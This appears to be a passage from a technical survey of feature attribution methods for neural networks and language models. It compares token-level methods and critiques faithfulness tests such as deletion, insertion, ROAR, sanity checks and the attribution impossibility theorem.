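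A negative score means that the typical replacement would have made the response more probable. Shilpika and colleagues used one such score to repair a prompt. A small Llama model had given a confused reply to a question about the Cassini space probe, in a prompt that labelled its text "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, and the model's top replacement for it was the end of the word "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the reply became coherent.

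They compared the method with five others, including LIME and occlusion, on six models. It was usually the best or close to it on their tests, including one in which they replaced the top-ranked tokens. But they used only seven prompts, which is too few to rank methods. The method also assumes that the model assigns sensible probabilities to the user's words, but chat training mostly teaches a model to predict its own replies.

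### Tests that keep different amounts of text

Many tests for language models remove tokens by zeroing their embeddings. Two common ones, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan adapted to generated text in 2024, do this at random and treat each attribution as a probability. If a token's score is si, between 0 and 1, Soft-NS keeps the token with probability si and Soft-NC keeps it with probability 1 − si. Both then measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved. If Δ is this distance and Δ0 is the distance when every embedding is zero,

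Soft-NS = max(0, Δ0 − Δ) / Δ0 and Soft-NC = Δ / Δ0.

Higher values are better for both metrics. A high Soft-NS means the high-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the output, and a high Soft-NC means removing those tokens changes the output.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in both. Soft-NS keeps as many tokens on average as the scores add up to, so a method can do better just by giving higher scores. For example, the scores (0.81, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01) keep 1.16 of four tokens on average, while (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) keep 1.8, although both rank the tokens identically. The effect was large when Huang and Chan tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights on film reviews:

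| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most text. Value zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the network, came last and kept the least text.

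The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. This changes the number of tokens kept but not their ranking. In the example with four tokens, the first set of scores is the square of the second, so the correction makes the two sets identical at any target. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

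On the same film reviews, the correction moved random scores from second place on Soft-NS to last, and value zeroing from last into the top two. But on the corrected Soft-NC, with single sentences from reviews, random scores came first with one of the two main models and second with the other. More generally, attribution methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context to do the task.

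The researchers' own method, Grad-ELLM, weights attention-based scores by gradients. It had the best average corrected Soft-NC on both models, while no method was consistently best on Soft-NS. But the researchers chose its number of layers separately for each model and data set, using its results on these same measures, so part of its lead may come from tuning. The corrected tests make the comparison between methods fairer, but they still zero out embeddings, so the altered prompts are no more natural than before.

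### Attention, curvature and masking combined

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three kinds of evidence about how a prompt token affects one output token:

ai = Mi × (0.5 × Si + 0.5 × Ii).

Mi measures how much information can flow from token i to the output through the attention layers, accounting for the size of what each layer passes on. These values add up to 1 across the prompt. Si measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes of the output's log-probability change with the token's embedding. It is based on the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, which is far too large to compute in full, so HETA estimates the relevant parts with random probes. Ii is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without token i. To remove the token, HETA can set its embedding to zero or replace it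 with an average or learned embedding. None of the three terms can be negative, so a token that makes the output less likely can't get a negative score.

A curvature term is meant to capture features that matter even where the gradient is zero, but it can miss them too. Pramanik and colleagues motivate the term with the example of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero although raising x1 above 2 would raise the output. The second derivatives are also zero there, so the curvature term misses this influence, which only a large enough change to the input can reveal.

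HETA's reported results are much better than those of other methods. In one test with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, and none of nine other methods scored above 2.05. However, Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected tests, so some of this lead may come from the size of HETA's attribution scores.

Another test uses 2,000 prompts, each built by joining an irrelevant story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the share of credit given to the evidence for the answer minus the share given to the story. By that definition it can't exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10, so it's hard to know what the comparison means.

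A third experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. The researchers replaced individual tokens' contributions inside GPT-J with those from another run and measured the drop in the correct token's log-probability. HETA's ranking correlated at 0.78 with these drops, compared with 0.53 without the attention term and 0.41 for gradients.

### Sentences and models behind an interface

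Many users can only send text to a model, so they have no access to its gradients, embeddings or probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a small substitute for such a model and explains the substitute.

The ESCI method first collects prompts and responses and turns each sentence into an embedding. It then trains an energy-based model, which assigns a number called the energy that is low for prompts and responses that belong together and high for mismatched ones. The mismatches include responses by people or other models, and fragments of prompts paired with fragments of the wrong responses. A second network then learns to give each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1 for a chosen response sentence. It is trained so that the weighted prompt has low energy with that sentence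 and the rest of the prompt has high energy, with a penalty that keeps the selection small.

In the substitute, removing a sentence means shrinking its embedding towards zero. The tests instead delete sentences from the actual prompt, and in two of the three measures the model then writes a new response. Each test scores how well the target sentence is preserved when only the selected sentences are kept, then subtracts the score when only the others are kept. The table shows this difference for a Llama model that wrote short biographies from lists of facts; higher is better.

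| Method | New text implies the target sentence | New text resembles the target sentence | Probability of the target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own ratings of the facts | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching looks for facts whose wording reappears in the response. It is by far the best method on the last measure and worse than ESCI on the first. LIME beat ESCI on all three measures. Rezaee and colleagues prefer the first measure because the others reward shared wording. That is a fair reason when the model paraphrases. But a model that writes a biography from a list of facts often copies them, and then shared wording is good evidence of where a sentence came from.

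ESCI needs fewer queries than LIME when explaining more than 20 prompts. LIME sent the model 1,000 altered prompts for each explanation, while ESCI needed 20,000 queries for training and none afterwards. But ESCI learns which sentences tend to go together, so it could attribute a response to a prompt sentence that fits the response even if that sentence had no effect on the model's output.

Deletion can also make a fact look unimportant because the model already knows it. If someone deletes a famous person's birthplace from the prompt, the model may still give it correctly, even if it relied on the prompt the first time. Rezaee and colleagues saw this in their own results, where the model often still produced the target sentence without the facts that had supposedly led to it.

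### Credit that passes through a reasoning trace

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a prompt token may influence the answer mainly through that reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a vision-language model answering a question about a picture in which an officer's cap is important evidence. Scores for direct influence ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to second.

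Their method, VTRACE, first estimates how much every token contributes directly to every later token in the attention layers. Before doing so, it subtracts the average contribution of all image patches from each patch, and the average of all prompt words from each word, so that only what is particular to a token counts. If W is the table of these direct contributions, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1, the total over all paths is

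R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix and γ sets the weight of longer paths. W² covers paths with one token in between, W³ covers paths with two, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs forward through the text. For example, if a patch contributes 0.5 to each of two reasoning words, and each word contributes 0.5 to the answer, the patch gets 0.5 in total with γ = 1, even if its direct contribution is zero.

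A token's final score also counts paths that pass through it, so several tokens can get credit for the same path. The scores rank tokens but don't satisfy completeness.

VTRACE then uses a two-player Shapley value to set the balance between image and text. It replaces all the image patches, all the prompt words, or both with the padding token's embedding, and measures the drop in the response's log-probability in each case. If the drops are 2, 3 and 6 respectively, the image gets (2 + 6 − 3)/2 = 2.5 and the text gets 3.5. VTRACE rescales the patches' scores to match the ratio of these two values.

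Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six collections of visual problems by removing and restoring tokens in order of score while holding the response fixed. VTRACE did better than all seven alternatives, including AttnLRP, the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The next table shows what each part of VTRACE adds when image and text tokens share one ranking.

| Version | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
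|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rebalancing image and text | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Most of the benefit comes from the indirect paths, which involve no replacement. The rebalancing depends on the padding token but changes the results only a little, so an unsuitable padding token would probably do limited harm here.

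HETA, one of the alternatives, came last or second to last on all six collections when the tests ranked only image patches. Its developers had tested it only on text, but the contrast with its large lead in their study is still a reason to try a method on one's own task before relying on it.

### The cost of long prompts

Leave-one-out scores need one run for each token, and each run takes longer when the prompt is longer. Doubling the prompt therefore at least quadruples the work. On film reviews, Huang and Chan measured these times per explanation with the 8-billion-weight Llama model:

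| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 points | 6.45 |
| ReAGent, which resamples words with a second language model | 17.50 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 |

Shilpika and colleagues' method needs far more computation because it tries the whole vocabulary at every position. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, even a 20-token prompt requires about a million altered prompts. They suggest trying only the most probable replacements, which would avoid most of the computation but leave out unlikely words that might have changed the response.

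Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA took 455 seconds to process 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens with GPT-J on an A100 processor, or 0.46 seconds per prompt. This is hard to reconcile with masking every token separately. The masked runs alone would take about 5 seconds per prompt, even if the processor ran at its full theoretical speed and each run reused all the computation for the tokens before the masked one.

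At 2,048 tokens, the reported time for 1,000 prompts rises to 1,230 seconds. Approximating the Hessian and splitting the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens cut the time to 580 seconds and lower the score on a deletion test from 0.58 to 0.55. Windows can miss a connection between an instruction at the start of a prompt and a detail near its end.

VTRACE avoids repeated runs by computing its table of contributions once. Explaining every generated token instead of one part of the response raised its typical time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP used 87 GB. But the table has an entry for every pair of tokens, so at 100,000 tokens it would have 10 billion entries and need about 20 GB even at two bytes each, not counting the model or any working copies.

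Scoring sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens requires fewer model runs and produces a smaller table of scores. It doesn't help when a long document states the same fact in several places. Each copy then gets a leave-one-out score near zero, because the model can still use the others when one is removed.

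## Testing an attribution and deciding what it shows

Nobody knows the correct attribution for most real networks. Simulated data can supply known answers, but someone judging an attribution for a photograph or a loan decision needs a test that works without them. The most popular tests change the input features in order of their attributed importance and measure how the output responds.

### Deletion and insertion

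The deletion test starts with the full input and replaces the features one at a time, beginning with the highest-scoring one. If r is the value that replaces a feature and u1, …, un is the order of removal, the score is

deletion = (1/n) Σ f(x with u1, …, uk replaced by r), for k = 1, …, n.

A low score on the deletion test is good because it means the output fell quickly. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high score is good. With images, researchers usually replace or restore a batch of pixels at each step and call the score the area under the curve.

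The replacement r is a reference, and it needn't be the one the attribution method used. A linear network shows how much the choice of r matters. Let f = 5·x1 + 4·x2 + 2·x3, with features between 0 and 1. At the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.9), the output is 6.2. The table gives the deletion scores of three rankings. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and the scores are averaged over it.

| Ranking, most important first | Zeros replace features | Noise replaces features | Noise added to features |
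|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: x1, x2, x3 | 2.00 | 6.17 | 10.37 |
| Gradient times input: x2, x1, x3 | 1.87 | 5.87 | 10.20 |
| Contribution compared with 0.5: x3, x2, x1 | 2.13 | 5.30 | 9.37 |

Gradient times input wins with zeros, but the third ranking wins with noise, although the network and the input are the same.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) give two proofs about linear networks in *Back to the Baseline*. In the first, removing a feature means setting it to zero, so removing feature i lowers the output by wi·xi, where wi is its weight. Any drop in the output carries over to every later step, so the best order removes the features with the largest wi·xi first. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and occlusion with zeros all produce this ranking. So does RISE, whose score on a linear network is half of wi·xi plus a constant shared by all features.

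The second proof adds uniform noise to each removed feature, which raises the feature by 0.5 on average and changes the output by 0.5·wi. Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by weight is best, which favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The proof has the wrong sign, because the deletion test gives the best score to the lowest output, and ranking by weight raises the output most, as the last column of the table shows.

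Their experiments also replace pixels with noise rather than adding noise to them. The expected fall from removing feature i is then wi·(xi − 0.5), so the best ranking comes from contributions measured against 0.5, the average of the noise. This correction strengthens their main point. On a linear network, the deletion and insertion tests each favour whichever method uses the same reference as the test.

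### Eleven references for one classifier

Picard and colleagues found a similar dependence in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images, and compared 11 ways of replacing pixels, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that someone promoting a new method could choose a replacement that favoured it.

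Insertion rankings were much steadier across 14,000 explanations. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how off-distribution each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, highly off-distribution images contributed 80% of the insertion score but 20% of the deletion score.

Deletion starts with a real photograph and accumulates most of its score before much of the photograph is removed. Insertion starts with only the reference, and a good ranking raises the output while most of the photograph is still missing. A method can therefore score well on insertion by quickly making the input resemble images the network was trained on, which may have little to do with how the network classified the original photograph. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that even blank black images can produce high confidence.

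A further test used a vision transformer, nine references and 6,000 explanations. Insertion rankings were less stable than before, and deletion rankings were just as unreliable.

A deletion test may rank methods differently when the reference changes, and each ranking may still be correct for its own reference. A test that replaces pixels with black measures the effect of turning them black, so a method that compares the input with grey may do badly on it even if its attributions are correct relative to grey. One such test is therefore not enough to rank methods in general.

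### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues want a test's reference, the values that replace pixels, to remove the information in those pixels while keeping the altered image familiar to the network. They measured removal by how much the network's logits shrank. None of the existing references did both well, and those that removed more information made the images less familiar. For most of the references they checked, the classifier confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of the reference.

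Filling deleted regions with an inpainting model produces more natural pictures, but the model can restore the information that the deletion test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The test removes the snow first, the inpainter fills the hole with snow, and the classifier's output hardly changes. In another example, one ranking selected pixels at random and another selected them in a structured way. The inpainter restored much the same picture in both cases, so the two rankings would get similar deletion scores.

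They conclude that the reference should depend on the network but not on the image. To make this reference, they adjust an image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's biases affect the logits. To keep the image from becoming pure noise, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the data and change only its phase. The resulting image looks very different from one network to another.

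This reference gave a better trade-off than the fixed ones. Part of that advantage comes from how the reference is built, because the familiarity test uses the same internal representation that the procedure drives to zero. If the procedure fully succeeds, the distance to the nearest training image can't exceed the size of the smallest training representation. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. A better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

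### Retraining after removal

An earlier test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), allows unnatural images but trains new networks on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar filling. The test computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the attributions are good, the new network should be much less accurate.

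The case for retraining is strong. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in every photograph, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the replacement values rather than from a loss of usable information.

They also tested a ranking they knew was wrong. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

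Across three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals at each ReLU) all did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The study needed 540 altered data sets, with five networks trained on each.

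The main objection is that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. In the earlier example, the network outputs x1 and ignores its copy, x2. If ROAR removes x1, the retrained network can use x2 instead and lose no accuracy. The test then counts x1 as unimportant, although the original network used only x1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and recommend testing at several levels of removal.

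Filling pixels with a fixed colour also leaves the outline of the removed region visible, and a retrained network may learn to recognise a class from that outline. ROAD ("remove and debias"), from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, changes how pixels are replaced to reduce such problems.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both tests. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when the removed half consisted of random pixels, but only 28% of the time when it was one randomly placed rectangle. ROAR therefore gives better scores to attributions that select compact regions, even when the position of those regions is random.

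They then blurred the attribution maps of several methods, using either a Gaussian filter or one that spreads the highest local values. The Gaussian filter improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and ROAD scores in 78. The other filter improved ROAR scores in 74 and ROAD scores in 76. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the filter has no access to the network. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source.

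Some improvements could still be real, because blurring can remove noise from a map and so improve the ranking, even though it adds no information. But noise removal can't explain the result for random rectangles. The bias may also account for part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

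### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that don't remove any pixels. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer or all at once, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares the trained network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. If a map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

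Some methods that had looked convincing failed the checks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM didn't depend on the network's weights or its training data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. It also notes that numerical similarity measures sometimes registered a clear change between maps that looked much the same.

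*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the images. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their maps can look alike for a legitimate reason. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed the modified checks. The plain gradient also passed.

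A failure on ordinary photographs therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a method's output does not depend on the network. Passing proves even less, because a faulty method can also pass. For a linear network with weights (w1, w2), the gradient is (w1, w2), so it changes when the weights are randomised and passes the check. A method that returned (w2, w1) would also pass, although it gives each feature the other's weight. Sarpong and Commey treat the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

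### Combining two orders of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make removal tests agree. These tests can remove the most influential regions first, which is called deletion, or the least influential first. Removing the least influential first gives the insertion curve in reverse, because it produces the same images as adding the most influential regions first, but in the opposite order. The table shows how three methods ranked under the two orders and two ways of filling the removed regions.

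| Filling | Most influential removed first | Least influential removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Changing either the order or the filling moves Integrated Gradients from first to last or back, and changing both restores the original ranking.

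To compare fillings, Blücher and colleagues removed random regions and averaged the probability that the classifier still gave to the original class. They treat a high average as a sign that the filling is reliable, but it can also mean that the filling has restored the object, as can a high score in Chang and colleagues' similar check. The type of filling affected this measure most, followed by the number of regions, the network and the shape of the regions. Two ResNet-50s reacted very differently to regions of a uniform colour because one had been trained with a more elaborate procedure that taught it to ignore such patches.

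Blücher and colleagues' combined score, the symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the curve when the least influential regions are removed first, minus the area when the most influential are removed first. A random ranking scores zero on average with any filling, because the filling affects both orders equally. They found that the score ranked the methods consistently across 40 combinations of filling, regions and network.

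Picard and colleagues then tried it with 12 attribution methods and ten references, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues' fillings all removed relatively little information. The three-feature network above shows why subtraction can't fully solve the problem. The combined score is still higher for gradient times input when zeros replace the features, and for contributions measured against 0.5 when noise does. Subtraction cancels the damage that a filling does to every ranking, but a method whose reference matches the filling keeps its advantage.

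*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the combined score, comparing methods on 1,000 images by their insertion score minus their deletion score. It also repeats the comparison with different ways of altering the pixels, a sensible precaution in any such study.

These removal tests all use only the order of the attributions, not their sizes. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure, infidelity, that does use their sizes. It changes each feature i by a random amount Ii, predicts that the output will change by Σ Ii·ai, and averages the squared error of the prediction. On a linear network, the gradient gets a perfect score of 0, because the output changes by exactly the sum of each weight times its feature's change. Contributions generally don't score 0 unless Ii is redefined as 1 for a removed feature and 0 for a kept one, and removal again requires a reference. Sarpong and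 Commey also cite evidence that common tests of faithfulness correlate only weakly with one another, so a method that comes first on one may come last on another.

### What a complete attribution can't reveal

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not answer the user's question. Kumar and colleagues' example showed that raising a feature with a large positive score can lower the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using an attribution to predict how the output will respond to a change in a feature can be no better than guessing.

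Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the network's output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with marginal removal meet both conditions. Shapley values with conditional removal can fail to be linear when features are correlated, because they may give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the network ignores.

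Four networks, each with a single feature, illustrate the theorem. The input is x = 1 and the reference is 0. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Network | Output up to x = 0.5 | Output above x = 0.5 | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 3x | 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 2x | 1 | 1 | No change |
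| D | 1 − x | x | 0 | Output rises |

Networks A, B and C have the same attribution, but each responds differently to a higher x. Network D is identical to A near the input but has a different attribution because the two networks differ near the reference.

Suppose someone wants to tell A from B using only the attribution. When they see a 1, they answer "the output rises" with some probability p. They are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, just as they would if the person ignored the attribution and flipped a coin.

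The theorem makes this general. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to one feature near the input, and any rule for choosing between them from the attributions. Let the rule's sensitivity and specificity be its lowest probabilities of being right, over all networks with the first response and all networks with the second. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The theorem has two main assumptions. Some of the reference data must lie outside the range of changes being considered, and the class of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any response within that range with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Each of the four functions above needs at most one bend. If there are many features, we can use networks that depend on only one of them, and the linear property then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

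The theorem limits what someone can infer from the attributions of a method that satisfies its two conditions, and Integrated Gradients satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey wrongly summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead for every network. For example, someone who knows the network is linear can infer its response exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For one simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under suitable conditions on the reference data.

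Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attributions could predict which way the output would move, and whether they could identify which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a local slope to stay accurate over a larger range.

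These experiments test whether contributions predict sensitivity, which completeness was not designed to ensure. In all four one-feature networks, the attribution correctly gives the change in output between the reference and the input. But people also use attributions to judge sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome. This inference can fail, as it does for network D, where the attribution is zero but the output still responds to x.

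### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. Running each of the four networks above once more, at x = 1.1, gives outputs of 1.1, 0.9, 1 and 1.1. These outputs show the direction of each network's response to that change and, correctly, no difference between A and D.

Checking whether a feature has any effect over a whole range takes more runs. Suppose the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a range of width δ, and its slope is never steeper than L. The output can't return to its original value until the feature has moved by at least ε/L from that point in either direction. If the point isn't too close to the end of the range, a random query has a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of detecting a change. With n queries, the probability of detecting it is therefore at least

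1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each query has at least a 40% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of five queries succeeds is at least about 92%. If the feature has no effect, the queries never produce a false alarm.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may matter together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. More efficient search methods exist, but it isn't clear which questions they are guaranteed to work for.

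Direct queries also rely on an assumption about how the features are related. Raising an applicant's income while leaving their tax payments unchanged may describe an applicant who couldn't exist, and the network's response may not apply to anyone. Someone who wants to know what would happen after a real pay rise has to change the related features too, which requires knowing how they depend on income.

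### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items. The table applies them to the marginal Shapley values, (3, −2), of the two-microphone network x1 − x2 at the input (3, 2).

| What to report | Entry for the two microphones |
|---|---|
| The network, its training and the output explained | x1 − x2, which recovers a voice from a noisy recording; the raw output, 1 |
| What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores | One reading per microphone; signed scores, not rescaled |
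| The reference | All training recordings, in which both readings average 0 |
| How missing features get their values | Marginal removal |
| The path or the plan for sampling subsets | All four subsets and both orders |
| Which mathematical properties hold | Completeness; a feature that the network ignores gets zero |
| Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds | None, because the calculation is exact |
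| The result of a randomisation check | With weights of 0.3 and 0.8, the scores change to (0.9, 1.6) |
| A test of faithfulness and a test of stability | Setting x1 to its average lowers the output by 3, and setting x2 to its average raises it by 2; changing a reading by 0.1 changes its score by 0.1 |
| Known ways the method can fail here | The second microphone gets a score although it carries no information about the voice; mixed recordings may be unrealistic |

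The second item matters for images because taking absolute values, smoothing the map or cutting off low scores can change the map's appearance as much as switching to a different attribution method.

The checklist requires a description of the reference but not evidence that it fits the data. A study that uses conditional removal should also report the fill-in model's error on held-out data, along with the error of at least one alternative. A study that uses a fixed reference should repeat the attribution with another reasonable reference and show which scores change. If the evidence includes a deletion or insertion test, the study should name the replacement used in the test and state whether the attribution method used the same replacement.

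The report should also state the question the attribution is meant to answer and limit its conclusion to that question. For the microphones, it could state that the second reading lowered the output by 2 compared with an average recording. That score wouldn't show that a louder hum would lower the output, because the network cancels the hum.
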